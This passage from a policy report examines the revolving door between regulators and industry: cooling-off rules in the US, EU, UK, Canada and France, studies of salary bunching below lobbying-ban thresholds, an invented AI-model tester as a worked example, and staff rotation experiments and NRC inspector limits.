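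Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious. In McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, one of the researchers emphasises that the bias appears even when the reviewer has no financial stake in the company and no continuing tie to the auditor. This fits Kwak's argument about group identity and supports it better than the experiment on Swiss army trainees does.

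Another possible explanation is that people who trained at the same firm learned the same habits, so a reviewer could miss an error because the accounting looks normal. A third is that some reviewers hope to return to their old firms. Treasury officials from Big Four firms have helped write tax rules that benefited their former clients, then returned to the firms with promotions and higher pay. All three explanations could account for a bias that fades with time. A useful test would be whether reviewers who later went back had missed more errors than those who did not.

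A past job does not always have this effect. deHaan and colleagues also studied SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and found them no more lenient than the others, though the data covered only 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case. The work is also different, because a trial lawyer takes over after someone else has found the suspected fraud, whereas a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong.

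Research on Brazilian health purchasing suggests that past and future industry jobs can have opposite effects. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a 2017 study by Barbosa and Straub in which officials who later joined private suppliers had bought goods at lower prices. Officials who had come from a supplier bought more from their old employer, and at higher prices.

### Expertise or connections?

Firms that hire former officials usually say they want expertise, but they may also be paying for connections. The two are hard to tell apart because officials gain both during the same years in government. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen separated them by studying how lobbyists' revenue changed when the US senator they had once worked for left office.

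Lobbyists' revenue fell when a senator they were connected to left office. Their knowledge of subjects such as tax law didn't change when the senator left, so the sudden drop measures the value of the connection. The remaining revenue could reflect expertise or friendships with other people still in Congress. De Chiara and Schwarz cite further research which found that lobbyists bring technical knowledge too, but that clients also value their access to legislators.

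A lobbyist may find it easier to trade on friendship with a senator than with a regulator, who has to justify decisions in court. There is some evidence from the SEC, though, where deHaan and colleagues found that the agency collected less money in cases where the defending law firms employed many of its former lawyers. They found no difference in how often criminal proceedings took place or how often the SEC charged the chief executive.

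The lower payments could come from friendship, or from the former officials' knowledge of how the SEC builds a case and where it is weak. Researchers could apply the senator test by checking whether a law firm's advantage shrinks when its lawyers' old colleagues leave the agency. If the advantage doesn't shrink, expertise is the more likely explanation. In either case, a lawyer who was tough while at the SEC may later help clients pay the agency less.

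## What do cooling-off rules forbid?

Most cooling-off rules forbid a former official only from contacting former colleagues at the agency on behalf of a new employer. The official can still tell the employer's staff what to write to the agency.

The rules differ in whom they cover, which acts they ban, how long the bans last, whether officials are paid while they wait, who can grant exceptions and what the penalty is. The best combination depends on what a government wants to prevent. The British government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* lists three worries. An official may favour a firm in the hope of a job there. A former official may exploit contacts or sensitive information. A firm may gain an unfair advantage by hiring someone who knows about coming policies or its competitors' secrets.

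A ban on lobbying makes a former official's contacts less useful, but it does little to weaken officials' hope of a job, because they can still take the job and the salary. Banning them from taking the job, or making them wait a long time, removes more of that reward. To protect secrets, a rule must also cover advice, because former officials can tell a new employer what they know without contacting the government.

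### The American statute

Section 207 of the US criminal code has been the main US cooling-off law since 1962. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 207*, the law's seven restrictions limit what people can do for a new employer, but none stops them from taking a job with any employer. Four of the restrictions matter most for people who leave a regulator.

| Who | What they may not do | How long |
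|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a case | Contact federal agencies or courts about that case | For life |
| Anyone who was responsible for a case in their last year | Contact federal agencies or courts about that case | Two years |
| Senior staff | Contact their old agency to seek official action on any subject | One year |
| The most senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries | Contact their old agency, or top officials elsewhere in the executive branch, to seek official action on any subject | Two years |

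Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, all four bans apply only when the former official is acting for someone else and intends to influence a decision. The two-year ban on cases covers even people who never worked on the case, as long as it was pending under their responsibility and they knew or should have known this.

A "case" here means something that involves specific parties, such as a contract, an investigation or an application. The US Department of Agriculture's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains that this does not normally include broad policymaking, such as drafting regulations. An official who wrote a safety rule for a whole industry can therefore leave, join a company and lobby the government about that rule. If the official was senior, the one-year ban only delays contact with the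 old agency. This is a large gap, because one rule can be worth more to an industry than any single case.

For most civil servants, "senior" status depends on pay, and the threshold is 86.5% of the second-highest rate on the government's executive pay scale. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), from the federal personnel office (OPM), lists that rate as $228,000, so the 2026 threshold is $197,220. Generals and admirals count as senior regardless of pay.

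The one-year ban covers even trivial requests. In an example from USDA, a former senior employee who wants to invite the agriculture secretary to speak at her new employer's conference must wait until a year has passed.

The director of the Office of Government Ethics can waive the one-year ban for a type of post if the ban makes recruitment too hard and a waiver would not allow undue influence. The president can waive any restriction, but only for officials returning to government-owned sites that contractors run, such as the Los Alamos laboratory, and for no more than 25 serving officials at a time. Anyone who breaks the law can be imprisoned for up to a year, or up to five years if the breach is wilful.

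### What stays legal

The Congressional Research Service (2007) describes the American laws as restricting mainly "representational" work, such as lobbying, with some narrow additional limits on officials who handle government purchasing. A former official can therefore start at a regulated company the day after leaving government, plan its case to the old agency, draft a letter for a colleague to sign and tell the colleague whom to call. The former official can also lobby Congress immediately, because the bans in the table cover only the executive branch and the courts.

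Congress has banned advice in a few situations. For a year, former officials may not use restricted information to advise anyone on a trade or treaty negotiation they worked on. During that year, former senior officials also may not help a foreign government or foreign political party influence an American agency. Congress has not written a similar ban on advising companies that an official used to regulate.

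An exception that matters particularly in technical fields lets former officials contact their old agency solely to provide scientific or technological information, under procedures the agency accepts. An agency head can also clear someone with outstanding technical qualifications to work on a particular case if it serves the national interest. These exceptions let a regulator hear from people who understand the product. But choosing which data to provide can influence a decision as much as an argument can, as when the battery maker submitted only its seven good fire tests.

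### Pledges that presidents add and revoke

Since 2009, several presidents have made their political appointees promise more than the statute requires. Barack Obama's pledge of January 2009 extended the one-year ban on contacting the old agency to two years. Donald Trump replaced that pledge in January 2017, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *E.O. 13770* (2017). Trump's *Executive Order 13770* (2017) made the new pledge a contract with the government that included a five-year ban on lobbying the appointee's old agency.

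Nobody served out the five years, because Trump lifted the pledge less than four years after the first staff signed it. Early on 20 January 2021, hours before his term ended, the White House (2021) released an order freeing current and former staff from the pledge as of noon that day. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Trump frees former aides from ethics pledge, lobbying ban* (2021) notes that Bill Clinton had signed a similar order in the last weeks of his presidency.

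Joe Biden introduced his own pledge the same day. The law firm Wiley's *President Biden Issues Ethics Executive Order for Appointees* (2021) summarises the pledge's restrictions on appointees entering and leaving government, and its ban on "golden parachutes", payments that some firms make to employees who leave for a government job. The pledge also addressed the biggest gap in the statute with a one-year ban on "shadow lobbying", in which former officials advise lobbyists without contacting the government themselves (The Hill, *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions*, 2025).

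Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* reports that he did not issue a new pledge. The Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order* quotes the advocacy group Common Cause calling this "somewhat hypocritical" because his first-term pledge had been fairly strong.

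In 2026, the statute is therefore the main limit on American officials who leave government. Nothing changed for career civil servants, who had never signed the pledges. For appointees, the pledges were a weak limit because the president could cancel them, even after the appointees had left.

### People who arrive from industry

A ban on lobbying after leaving government would not have stopped the SEC accountants from reviewing companies audited by their old firms. The usual rule for people entering government is recusal, which means staying out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

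Section 208 of the criminal code requires American officials to stay out of any matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, a young child or a company with which they are discussing a job. An official who owns shares in a company can either sell them (divestment) or avoid working on matters that affect the company. The official's agency can also grant a waiver if it judges the holding too small to affect the official's work.

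Officials can remain loyal to a former employer even after selling their shares in it, so federal ethics regulations also require them to stay out of cases involving a firm that employed them within the past year, unless their agency decides that it needs them. A year seems short compared with the three to five years when the bias at the SEC was strongest. Trump's first pledge went further for former lobbyists, who had to stay out of matters they had lobbied on until two years had passed.

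The rules are looser for special government employees, who are usually outside experts working for the government for no more than 130 days a year. Many keep their private jobs. They too must avoid conflicts of interest, but an agency can grant a waiver to an advisory committee member if the need for that person's expertise outweighs the conflict. When they leave, the lifetime ban and the two-year ban on cases apply to them, but the one-year ban applies only if they worked at least 60 days in their last year. An expert who advised a regulator for 59 days could contact it for a company a week after leaving, about anything except the cases covered by the other two bans.

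Firms can also lend employees to an agency. Under one such programme, the statute treats them as senior whatever they earn. For a year after they return, they also may not help anyone else deal with the agency over a contract, even if they do not contact the agency themselves.

### The European Union

EU rules cover the job itself as well as lobbying. Under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, the employment law for EU civil servants, officials must tell their old institution about any work they plan to take up within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid the work or attach conditions (European Commission, 2022). The same duties apply to temporary and contract staff (European Economic and Social Committee, 2025).

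Conditions on a former official's new job can restrict more than American law does. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory lists examples in *New EU Staff Regulations adopted* (2013), including bans on contacting former colleagues and on working on files the person used to handle. A ban on working on old files would cover behind-the-scenes advice.

Senior officials also face a 12-month lobbying ban, which the EU added in 2013. According to the European Committee of the Regions (2025), it covers contact with staff of their former institution on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. Institutions must impose this ban "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions.

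What cooling-off rules forbid depends mostly on how an institution uses its discretion. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, stresses that work is a fundamental right, so any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. Outright refusals are rare. In *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020), Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Commission rejected 0.62% of its officials' requests in 2019. That figure leaves out jobs the Commission approved with conditions, and people who expected a refusal may never have asked. The group's main example is an official who announced in May 2020 that she would lead Facebook's EU lobbying office, less than three months after leaving the Commission.

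European Commissioners, the politicians who head the Commission, have a separate code. It extended their cooling-off period from 18 months to two years, and to three for a former president (European Commission, 2017). During this period, they face restrictions on lobbying the Commission. The European Ombudsman notes that they must give two months' notice of a new job and that their duty of integrity and discretion has no time limit.

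### The United Kingdom

British ministers and top civil servants used to take job offers to an advisory committee called ACOBA. The government closed it on 13 October 2025 and split its work, according to *ACOBA's closure* (2025), an official notice. Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the most senior officials apply to the Civil Service Commission. The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* notes that the government changed who gives the advice but kept the same rules.

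Unlike the American statute, the rules can delay the start of a job. Permanent secretaries, who run government departments, normally wait at least three months before starting outside work. *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* sets the same minimum for former members of the Cabinet. For both groups, the wait can last up to two years, and a ban on lobbying the government normally lasts two years.

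Officials below the top two grades have to apply for permission only in certain circumstances, for example if they made regulatory decisions about the new employer in their last two years. Their own department then decides. The department should try to find other work for anyone who has to wait, and it can consider paying them if it can't find any.

The conditions can cover more than direct lobbying. In 2025 a special adviser, a political aide to ministers, joined the consultancy Flint Global. The Cabinet Office's *business appointment rules advice, July to September 2025* (2025) shows that for two years he could not lobby the government for the firm or use his government contacts to influence policy on its behalf.

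Enforcement is the weak point. ACOBA's advice had no legal force, and its former chair Lord Pickles called it "toothless". In July 2026, after ACOBA had closed, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a public standards body, found that the rules still lacked meaningful sanctions, as Allott (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*. The commission recommended exploring penalties, including for employers, and publishing a register of serious breaches. Legal experts had concluded that the rules would be enforceable only with criminal sanctions, which the commission feared could deter talented people from joining the public sector.

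The Civil Service Commission (2026) opened a public consultation in June on improving the process for civil servants and special advisers, so more changes may follow.

### Two stricter regimes

Canada's ban is unusually long. Former ministers, members of parliament and senior officials may not lobby the federal government for five years, according to AALEP's *Current Revolving Door Rules in the EU Institutions*, an older comparison by an association of lobbyists. However, Canada's Lobbying Act is less strict for company employees than for hired lobbyists. A former official who works for a company breaks the ban only if lobbying is a significant part of the job, and can still advise the company's other lobbyists.

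France bans officials from working for organisations they used to supervise or inspect until three years have passed, according to Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group. This ban is shorter than Canada's but would do more to prevent a firm from rewarding a lenient inspector with a job, because Canada's rule wouldn't affect an inspector who never intended to lobby.

### An invented official under two sets of rules

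Suppose Elena tests AI models for a government agency that must approve each model before its release. She personally tested Alder, one of a developer's models. In her last year at the agency, the team she led tested Birch, another of the developer's models, without her involvement. She then joins the developer. Suppose also that she counts as senior under both American and EU rules.

| | United States | European Union |
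|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Elena can start work and give any advice out of sight. She cannot ask her old agency for official action on anything, or lobby any other federal agency about Alder or Birch | Elena can start work if her old institution has allowed it, subject to any conditions. She cannot lobby its staff about matters she was responsible for in her last three years |
| Month 13 | She can lobby her old agency about new models and general testing rules, but not about Alder or Birch | The 12-month lobbying ban has ended, but other conditions may still apply |
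| Month 25 | She can lobby about Birch, but never about Alder | She can lobby about both models. Her duty of integrity and discretion continues |

In the United States, Elena could explain to her new colleagues on her first day how the agency's testers think and which results worry them. She could also help write the developer's next submission about Alder, as long as she did not reveal confidential information, which other laws protect. An EU institution could forbid that work for two years, but the ban would not be automatic.

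Her salary affects what American law forbids. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) lists pay of $151,661 to $228,000 for senior scientific posts, so she could be above or below the $197,220 threshold. If she had earned $190,000, she could have contacted her old agency on day 1 about the developer's newest model, or about testing rules she had helped to write. In the EU, a technical expert without a management post might not count as a senior official. The 12-month ban would then not apply, and what she could do would depend on the conditions.

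The lifetime ban on Alder may also be short in practice. If the developer releases an updated version a year later, it is unclear whether approving the update counts as the same case. USDA tells its staff to compare the facts, issues, parties and confidential information involved, to consider how much time has passed, and to ask whether an important federal interest continues. An update with new training and new test results could well count as a new case, and Elena could then lobby for its approval once her first year was over.

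## Do cooling-off periods work, and what do they cost?

A cooling-off period should weaken an official's reason to favour a future employer, because it makes the official less useful to that employer for a while. It may also discourage good people from working for the regulator. Both effects are hard to measure, because a ban usually starts for every official at once, leaving no comparison group. The American one-year ban on contacting a former agency is an exception. For most civil servants it applies only if their basic pay reaches a threshold, so two colleagues with almost the same salary can face different rules.

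### Officials who stay just under the threshold

The one-year lobbying ban applies to officials paid above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who hopes to lobby soon after leaving can avoid the ban by turning down a raise or promotion. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) looked for signs of this in nearly 22 million federal pay records from 2004 to 2021, one per employee per year. Only 2.2% of the records were above the threshold.

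They used bunching estimation to detect an unusual concentration of salaries near the threshold. They counted the employees in each $1,000 band of pay and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the threshold. The curve estimates how many people would have been in those bands if the threshold made no difference. If officials are avoiding the ban, more people than the curve predicts will earn just below the threshold, and fewer will earn just above it.

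Suppose the curve predicts that 100 people at an agency will earn up to $5,000 more than the threshold. Only 60 do, and there are 40 more people than predicted just below it. The likely explanation is that 40 of the 100 held their pay down, and that those most eager to stay below the threshold gave up about $5,000 a year.

Government pay scales also cause salaries to cluster, because people wait at the top of a grade for promotion. Kalmenovitz and colleagues adjusted for this and repeated the test at a false threshold $20,000 lower. They found clustering at 33 of 166 agencies at the real threshold, but at only two at the false one. The 33 included the SEC and several bank regulators, but not the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency. They tended to be more independent of elected politicians, and the industries that lobbied them paid better.

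On average, officials at these agencies would give up as much as $6,400 a year to stay under the threshold. Of those who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold, 49% gave up pay to stay under it. Only 4.3% of staff at the 33 agencies were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. The estimates for single agencies are very imprecise; the SEC's share, for example, is 36%, with a standard error of about 32 percentage points.

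The officials who clustered below the threshold were good at their jobs. Compared with others whose pay had come within $50,000 of it, they had received nearly 30% more promotions and 22% larger bonuses. But as an official's pay approached the threshold, the yearly chance of promotion fell by 2.8 percentage points for every $5,000, from an average of 9%. The chance of a bonus, which does not count towards the threshold, did not fall significantly. So one drawback of the ban, at least in its American form, is that some capable officials avoid senior posts.

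These officials were also more likely to leave government. Among people who left, they were more than twice as likely as average to become registered lobbyists, though fewer than one in 200 did.

### The SEC before and after the ban

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a rule change at the SEC as a natural experiment, comparing salaries with and without the one-year ban. In 2003 the Office of Government Ethics exempted SEC staff from the ban, because large pay rises would have pushed many of them over the salary threshold. The exemption ended in April 2014, at the SEC's request. SEC salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended, which is strong evidence that officials were avoiding the ban rather than getting stuck on a pay scale.

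The researchers then compared enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold, above or below, between 2010 and 2017. From 2014, lawyers above it had less to gain from pleasing a future employer. If the hope of a job makes lawyers lenient, those above the threshold should have become stricter than those below. Under the reputation hypothesis, they should have become more lenient, because they also had less reason to impress future employers.

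Before the change, lawyers above and below the threshold were about equally likely to bring an enforcement case in a given year. Afterwards, those above it were 35 percentage points more likely to do so, adjusting for each lawyer's office, experience and number of colleagues on the same side of the threshold. They were also more likely to bring fraud cases and cases that the defendant contested.

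Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe this as a rise in enforcement by the lawyers above the threshold. But in their simplest comparison, the chance that one of those lawyers brought a case barely changed, falling by about two percentage points, while the chance for lawyers below the threshold fell by 40 points. Part of that larger fall may have come from more lawyers below the threshold competing for the same cases, since their share of this group rose from 64% to 94%. The researchers adjust for the number of colleagues to try to account for this.

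A more difficult problem is that lawyers could choose which side of the threshold they were on. After 2014, anyone who wanted an industry job had a reason to stay below it, and the few who remained above it may already have been the most committed to public service. The gap could therefore exist even if the ban made nobody stricter.

Even so, the lawyers who kept their options open brought fewer cases. The earlier study by deHaan and colleagues could not have detected this leniency, because it had no data on cases the SEC never brought.

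Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that the 33 agencies had 15% fewer paperwork rules in force than other agencies. This is weak evidence of leniency, because a bank regulator and a veterans' department do different work.

### Doubling the ban, or abolishing it

To estimate what other rules would do, Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model of an official who is deciding whether to accept a raise that would trigger the ban. In its simplest form, the largest share of pay that the official will give up to avoid the ban is

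λθτ ÷ (r − μ)

Here λ (lambda) is the yearly chance of a private job offer, θ (theta) is the value of the private job relative to the government one, and τ (tau) is the share of private earnings lost to the ban. The official discounts future income at interest rate r, and pay grows at a yearly rate of μ (mu).

Suppose an official has a 10% chance each year of being offered a private job worth 1.2 times their government one. A one-year ban takes up 4% of a 25-year career. With a discount rate of 10% and pay growth of 4%, the official will give up as much as 8% of their pay to avoid the ban. Under the 2021 threshold, someone who could earn up to about $187,000 would stay at $172,400. A two-year ban takes up 8% of the career, so the official will give up as much as 16% of their pay. Even someone who could earn $205,000 would then stay below the threshold.

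In the full model, officials also choose how lenient to be. Leniency raises their future pay, but the agency may catch them. The table shows average results for 32 of the 33 agencies, relative to the existing one-year ban.

| Policy | Pay officials will give up to avoid the ban | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban | 99% more | 0.5% less | 0.13% smaller |
| No ban | None | 1.7% more | 0.18% larger |
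| One-year ban, with leniency twice as costly to officials | 50% less | 50% less | 4.1% smaller |

A longer ban has little effect in this model because so many officials can avoid it by staying below the threshold. Officials above the threshold become less lenient because they have less to gain. Those who stay below it have given up more pay, and they are more lenient to make up for it. At the SEC, the second effect is slightly larger, so a two-year ban increases leniency by 0.4%.

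The third policy doubles the cost of leniency to represent closer monitoring. In an article on their results, Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that this may work better than a longer ban, because officials cannot escape it by refusing a raise. But the 50% figure comes almost entirely from the model's assumption that the cost of leniency rises with the square of leniency. Under that assumption, doubling the cost automatically cuts leniency by about half. The researchers did not study any agency that had increased its monitoring.

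The size of the other effects is also uncertain. Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarizes an April 2023 draft, reports that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2%. The abstract of another early draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues gives 2.7%. The 0.5% in the table comes from the October 2023 version, which also found clustering at 33 agencies instead of 13. All versions suggest that a longer ban with the same threshold would have a small effect. They may overstate it, because the model treats the ban as a lost year of income, but officials under the ban can still take a job and give advice out of sight.

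### What happened in Congress and the states

Congress has a similar rule for its own staff. Since 1989, those who earn at least 75% of a member's salary have had to wait a year before lobbying their former colleagues. Enforcement was weak until the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, which followed a scandal over the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. The Act required these staff to report job negotiations within three business days, and required Congress to publish details of who was under a ban.

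Cain and Drutman (2014) compared staff above the threshold with staff who earned between 60% and 75% of a member's salary. After the Act, the higher-paid staff became less likely than the others to become lobbyists within a year of leaving. This is the best evidence that a cooling-off period can slow the revolving door, but it probably overstates the effect. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, demand for staff without a ban rose at the same time, so lobbying firms may have hired different people from the same offices. Staff could also switch groups by changing their pay.

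Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* shows that some congressional staff kept their salaries below the threshold to avoid the lobbying ban. She studied 59,471 full-time staff who worked in Congress between 2001 and 2016. Before the Act, salaries did not cluster at the threshold. Afterwards, about 18% more staff earned just below it than just above. A senior staff member told her about a colleague who had refused a raise, saying "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban."

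After the Act, 796 people dropped from above the threshold to below it, most of them without a demotion. In the year they dropped below it, they were two to three percentage points more likely to leave for a lobbying job, when the average likelihood was 1.5%. In their first calendar year out of Congress, they brought in an estimated $215,000 in lobbying revenue, while lobbyists under the ban brought in $98,000. The difference was similar a year later and then almost disappeared.

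These people chose to cut their pay, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. But the timing suggests that the ban reduced what former staff could sell while it lasted, and that a year was too short to do lasting damage to their contacts. In Bils and Judd's theoretical model (*Working for the Revolving Door*, 2025), a lobbyist's connections lose value as former colleagues leave government. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' data, about 10% of federal employees left each year. At that rate, about 90% of a former official's colleagues would still be in government after one year, and about 59% after five.

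The evidence from the states is mixed. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, Law and Long (2012) found that bans on state utility commissioners, who regulate electricity prices, held down prices for industrial customers for a while but had no effect on prices for households or commercial customers. Strickland (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods for state legislators did not significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists. A ban on contacting former colleagues does not stop anyone from becoming a lobbyist, but it could still limit a lobbyist's influence.

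### The case against longer bans

Opponents of longer bans worry most about recruitment. A talented engineer or lawyer may accept a government salary for a few years only because a better-paid job will follow. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that a two-year ban would leave an agency of 5,000 staff with about six or seven fewer people. But they assumed how strongly people respond to lifetime pay rather than measuring it, and they didn't account for differences in ability. Since the officials who avoided the threshold were better than average, an agency could lose some of its best people under a tighter ban.

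Law and Long's study offers some support for this worry. Commissioners under the bans served shorter terms and struggled to find private jobs afterwards, which may mean states were appointing weaker candidates. It may also just mean the bans worked, since a ban makes a person harder to employ.

The evidence about politicians is clearer. Crawford (2025), in *What ‘Revolving Door’ Laws Really Accomplish*, discusses Boston University research on how these laws affect elections. In states that adopted them, fewer new candidates ran for the legislature and incumbents were less likely to leave, so more seats went uncontested. Moderates and independents were especially likely not to run.

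A regulator's technical staff may respond differently. Employers hire former legislators in large part for their contacts, while an engineer who can test aircraft software is useful to a manufacturer even if she never speaks to her old agency. A ban on lobbying should therefore put off few engineers, but a ban on working for the manufacturer could put off many more, particularly in a field with few employers.

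Another objection is that officials will work less hard if they cannot expect a good job afterwards. Shepherd and You argue in *Exit Strategy* that the prospect of lobbying work leads congressional staff to show off their legislative skills. Wirsching notes that this makes the members they work for more productive. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang suggest that senior regulators may similarly use active regulation and enforcement to show employers that they are competent.

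That conflicts with the finding of leniency in *Closing the Revolving Door*, although Kalmenovitz worked on both studies. The results may differ because senior regulators are more visible and can earn a reputation that a lawyer in a regional office cannot. A lobbying ban leaves in place most of the incentive to impress future employers by working hard, because it reduces the value of an official's contacts for a year or two but not the value of their skill.

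The economist Yeon-Koo Che argued in 1995 that a government may do better to tolerate some collusion between officials and firms. An official can offer a firm silence in exchange for a job only after finding something the firm wants hidden. The prospect of a job therefore gives officials a reason to investigate harder, and the public benefits if they still report enough of what they find.

Suppose an inspector with no hope of an industry job finds 20 faults a year and reports them all, but the hope of such a job would make her work harder and find 50. The public is better off if she hides 20 of the 50 to please possible employers, because she still reports 30, but worse off if she hides 40 and reports only 10. Nobody has measured these proportions at a real agency, and the severity of the hidden faults may matter more than their number. A firm has the strongest reason to reward silence about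 the most dangerous faults, so Che's argument is more persuasive for minor breaches than for a flaw that could bring down an aircraft.

Tabakovic and Wollmann urge caution for a more practical reason, that restrictions could deter competent patent examiners. It is unclear how many a ban would affect. Chicago Booth reports that about 1,000 of the examiners in their study left to become patent practitioners. Others may have joined hoping to do the same but changed their minds. A short ban on dealing with the patent office would also burden examiners much more than most officials, because dealing with that office is the main part of a patent lawyer's job.

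### Better designs

The clearest fault in the American bans is the pay threshold, because officials can control which side of it they are on. A ban based on what people did in office, like France's three-year ban, would be harder to avoid. An inspector who had supervised a firm would have to wait before dealing with it, whatever the inspector earned.

Such a rule would cover many junior officials who are now free to take any job, so it could deter more recruits than the simulations indicate. Limiting it to firms whose cases the official had handled would deter fewer, but it would miss favours to firms that the official hoped to join and never did. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest keeping the link to pay but tightening the restrictions gradually as salaries rise, so that no single raise makes a large difference, though they have not tested this.

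*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the revolving door takes different forms. This is a good reason to let agencies have different rules. A long ban makes more sense for an official who decides alone and out of public view than for one whose work appears in court records.

If officials received paid leave during a one-year ban, their contacts would still become outdated, but they would not lose a year's income, so they would have less reason to refuse a promotion or avoid government work altogether. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff who earn an average of $150,000, and 50 of them leave for industry each year. Paying all 50 for a year would cost $7.5 million. The pay would have to depend on staying away from the industry, including not giving unofficial advice, or the public would be paying people to prepare for their next job. Paid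 leave would also not stop an official from being lenient in the hope of a job that starts a year later.

Making officials disclose job talks is less burdensome than a cooling-off period and affects only those already thinking of leaving. A supervisor who knows about the talks can take the official off the firm's cases and check their recent decisions. The 2007 Act introduced disclosure for congressional staff alongside stricter enforcement of the ban, so the effect of disclosure alone is unknown. The main weakness of disclosure is that an official can favour a firm for years before any talks begin. Publishing the details can also backfire, because, as Wirsching points out, lobbying firms can learn from the notices who is under a ban and who is free to start work at once.

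Higher public pay would make leaving less attractive and might help with recruitment, but it is expensive because the money also goes to people who would have stayed anyway. At the same invented agency, a $20,000 raise for everyone would cost $20 million a year. Under the American rules, it would also push more people over the pay threshold, which is why the SEC got its exemption in 2003. An official who is sure of never being caught doing favours can take both the higher salary and the industry job. A raise discourages favours most when officials could lose it, so it would work best alongside regular checks on their decisions.

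## Does moving staff between posts prevent close ties with firms?

Staff rotation moves officials between posts on a schedule so that none oversees the same firm for long. Unlike a cooling-off period, which starts only when an official leaves, it applies while officials are still in their jobs. The German federal government ordered rotation in 1998 for posts vulnerable to corruption. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes customs services that move officers from one office to another.

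The case for moving staff is that favours depend on trust, which people usually build by dealing with each other many times. If both sides know that the official will move next year, neither can expect much in return for a favour.

Over the same years of contact, the official also learns how the firm works, where it keeps its records and which of its engineers answer questions honestly. Each time a regulator moves an official to a new post, it loses some of this knowledge and becomes easier to mislead.

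### A bribery game in the laboratory

In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Abbink (2004) tested the first half of this argument with student volunteers in Bonn. His working paper, *Staff Rotation* (1999), describes the game. One player acts as a firm and the other as an official, although the instructions do not mention firms, officials or bribes. In each of 30 rounds, the firm can offer the official up to nine "talers", which the players later exchange for real money. Making an offer costs the firm two talers, and the official receives three times what the firm pays. Each accepted bribe carries a 0.3% risk that both players lose all their earnings and drop out.

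The official then decides either honestly or in the firm's favour. A decision in the firm's favour costs each of the 16 other people in the session three talers, or 48 in total. The table shows what happens with a bribe of six talers if nobody is caught.

| | Firm gets | Official gets | Others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe, favourable decision | 48 | 48 | 48 |
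| Bribe, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |

An official who takes the bribe but still decides honestly gains six talers in that round. This is short-sighted if the official faces the same firm every round, because the firm will probably stop paying, and the official then earns 12 talers less in each later round. An official who faces a new firm every round has no such income to lose, and a firm that expects to be cheated has no reason to pay.

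Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new players whom a computer paired afresh in every round. The average bribe offered fell by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. Harmful decisions fell even more, from 43.3% of rounds to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour.

Later experiments show the effect of rotation on officials more clearly than its effect on firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

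Abbink's officials had nothing to learn about the firms, so the game could not show what an agency loses by rotating staff. He acknowledges this, and adds that a real administration could seldom give a firm a different official every time. The players were also anonymous, so a new official could not know how a firm had treated the previous official.

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a firm can keep trading future jobs for favours even though it deals with a different expert each time, because experts can see whom it has hired before. The patent office is close to a real example, because examiners favoured their future employers despite the nearly random assignment of applications. Rotation should therefore work better against favours that depend on one relationship than against favours done in the hope of a job somewhere in the industry.

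### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Congress worried early on that inspectors would lose their objectivity through daily contact with plant staff, and the NRC responded partly by limiting how long they could stay at a plant. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) traces the history of the limit up to 1997, but the limit has changed since then.

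| When | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving was expensive and many inspectors were quitting |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves were likely to drive out experienced people |
| 1988 | 5 years | To protect objectivity and bring in a fresh view |
| Planned in 1997, in force by 2022 | 7 years | The plan began as a way to save money on moves |
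| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

The 1984 change followed an audit by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which works for Congress. The audit found that inspectors typically took one to two years to get to know a plant fully. An inspector would therefore work with full knowledge of a plant for only one or two years under a three-year limit, but could do so for eight or nine under a ten-year limit.

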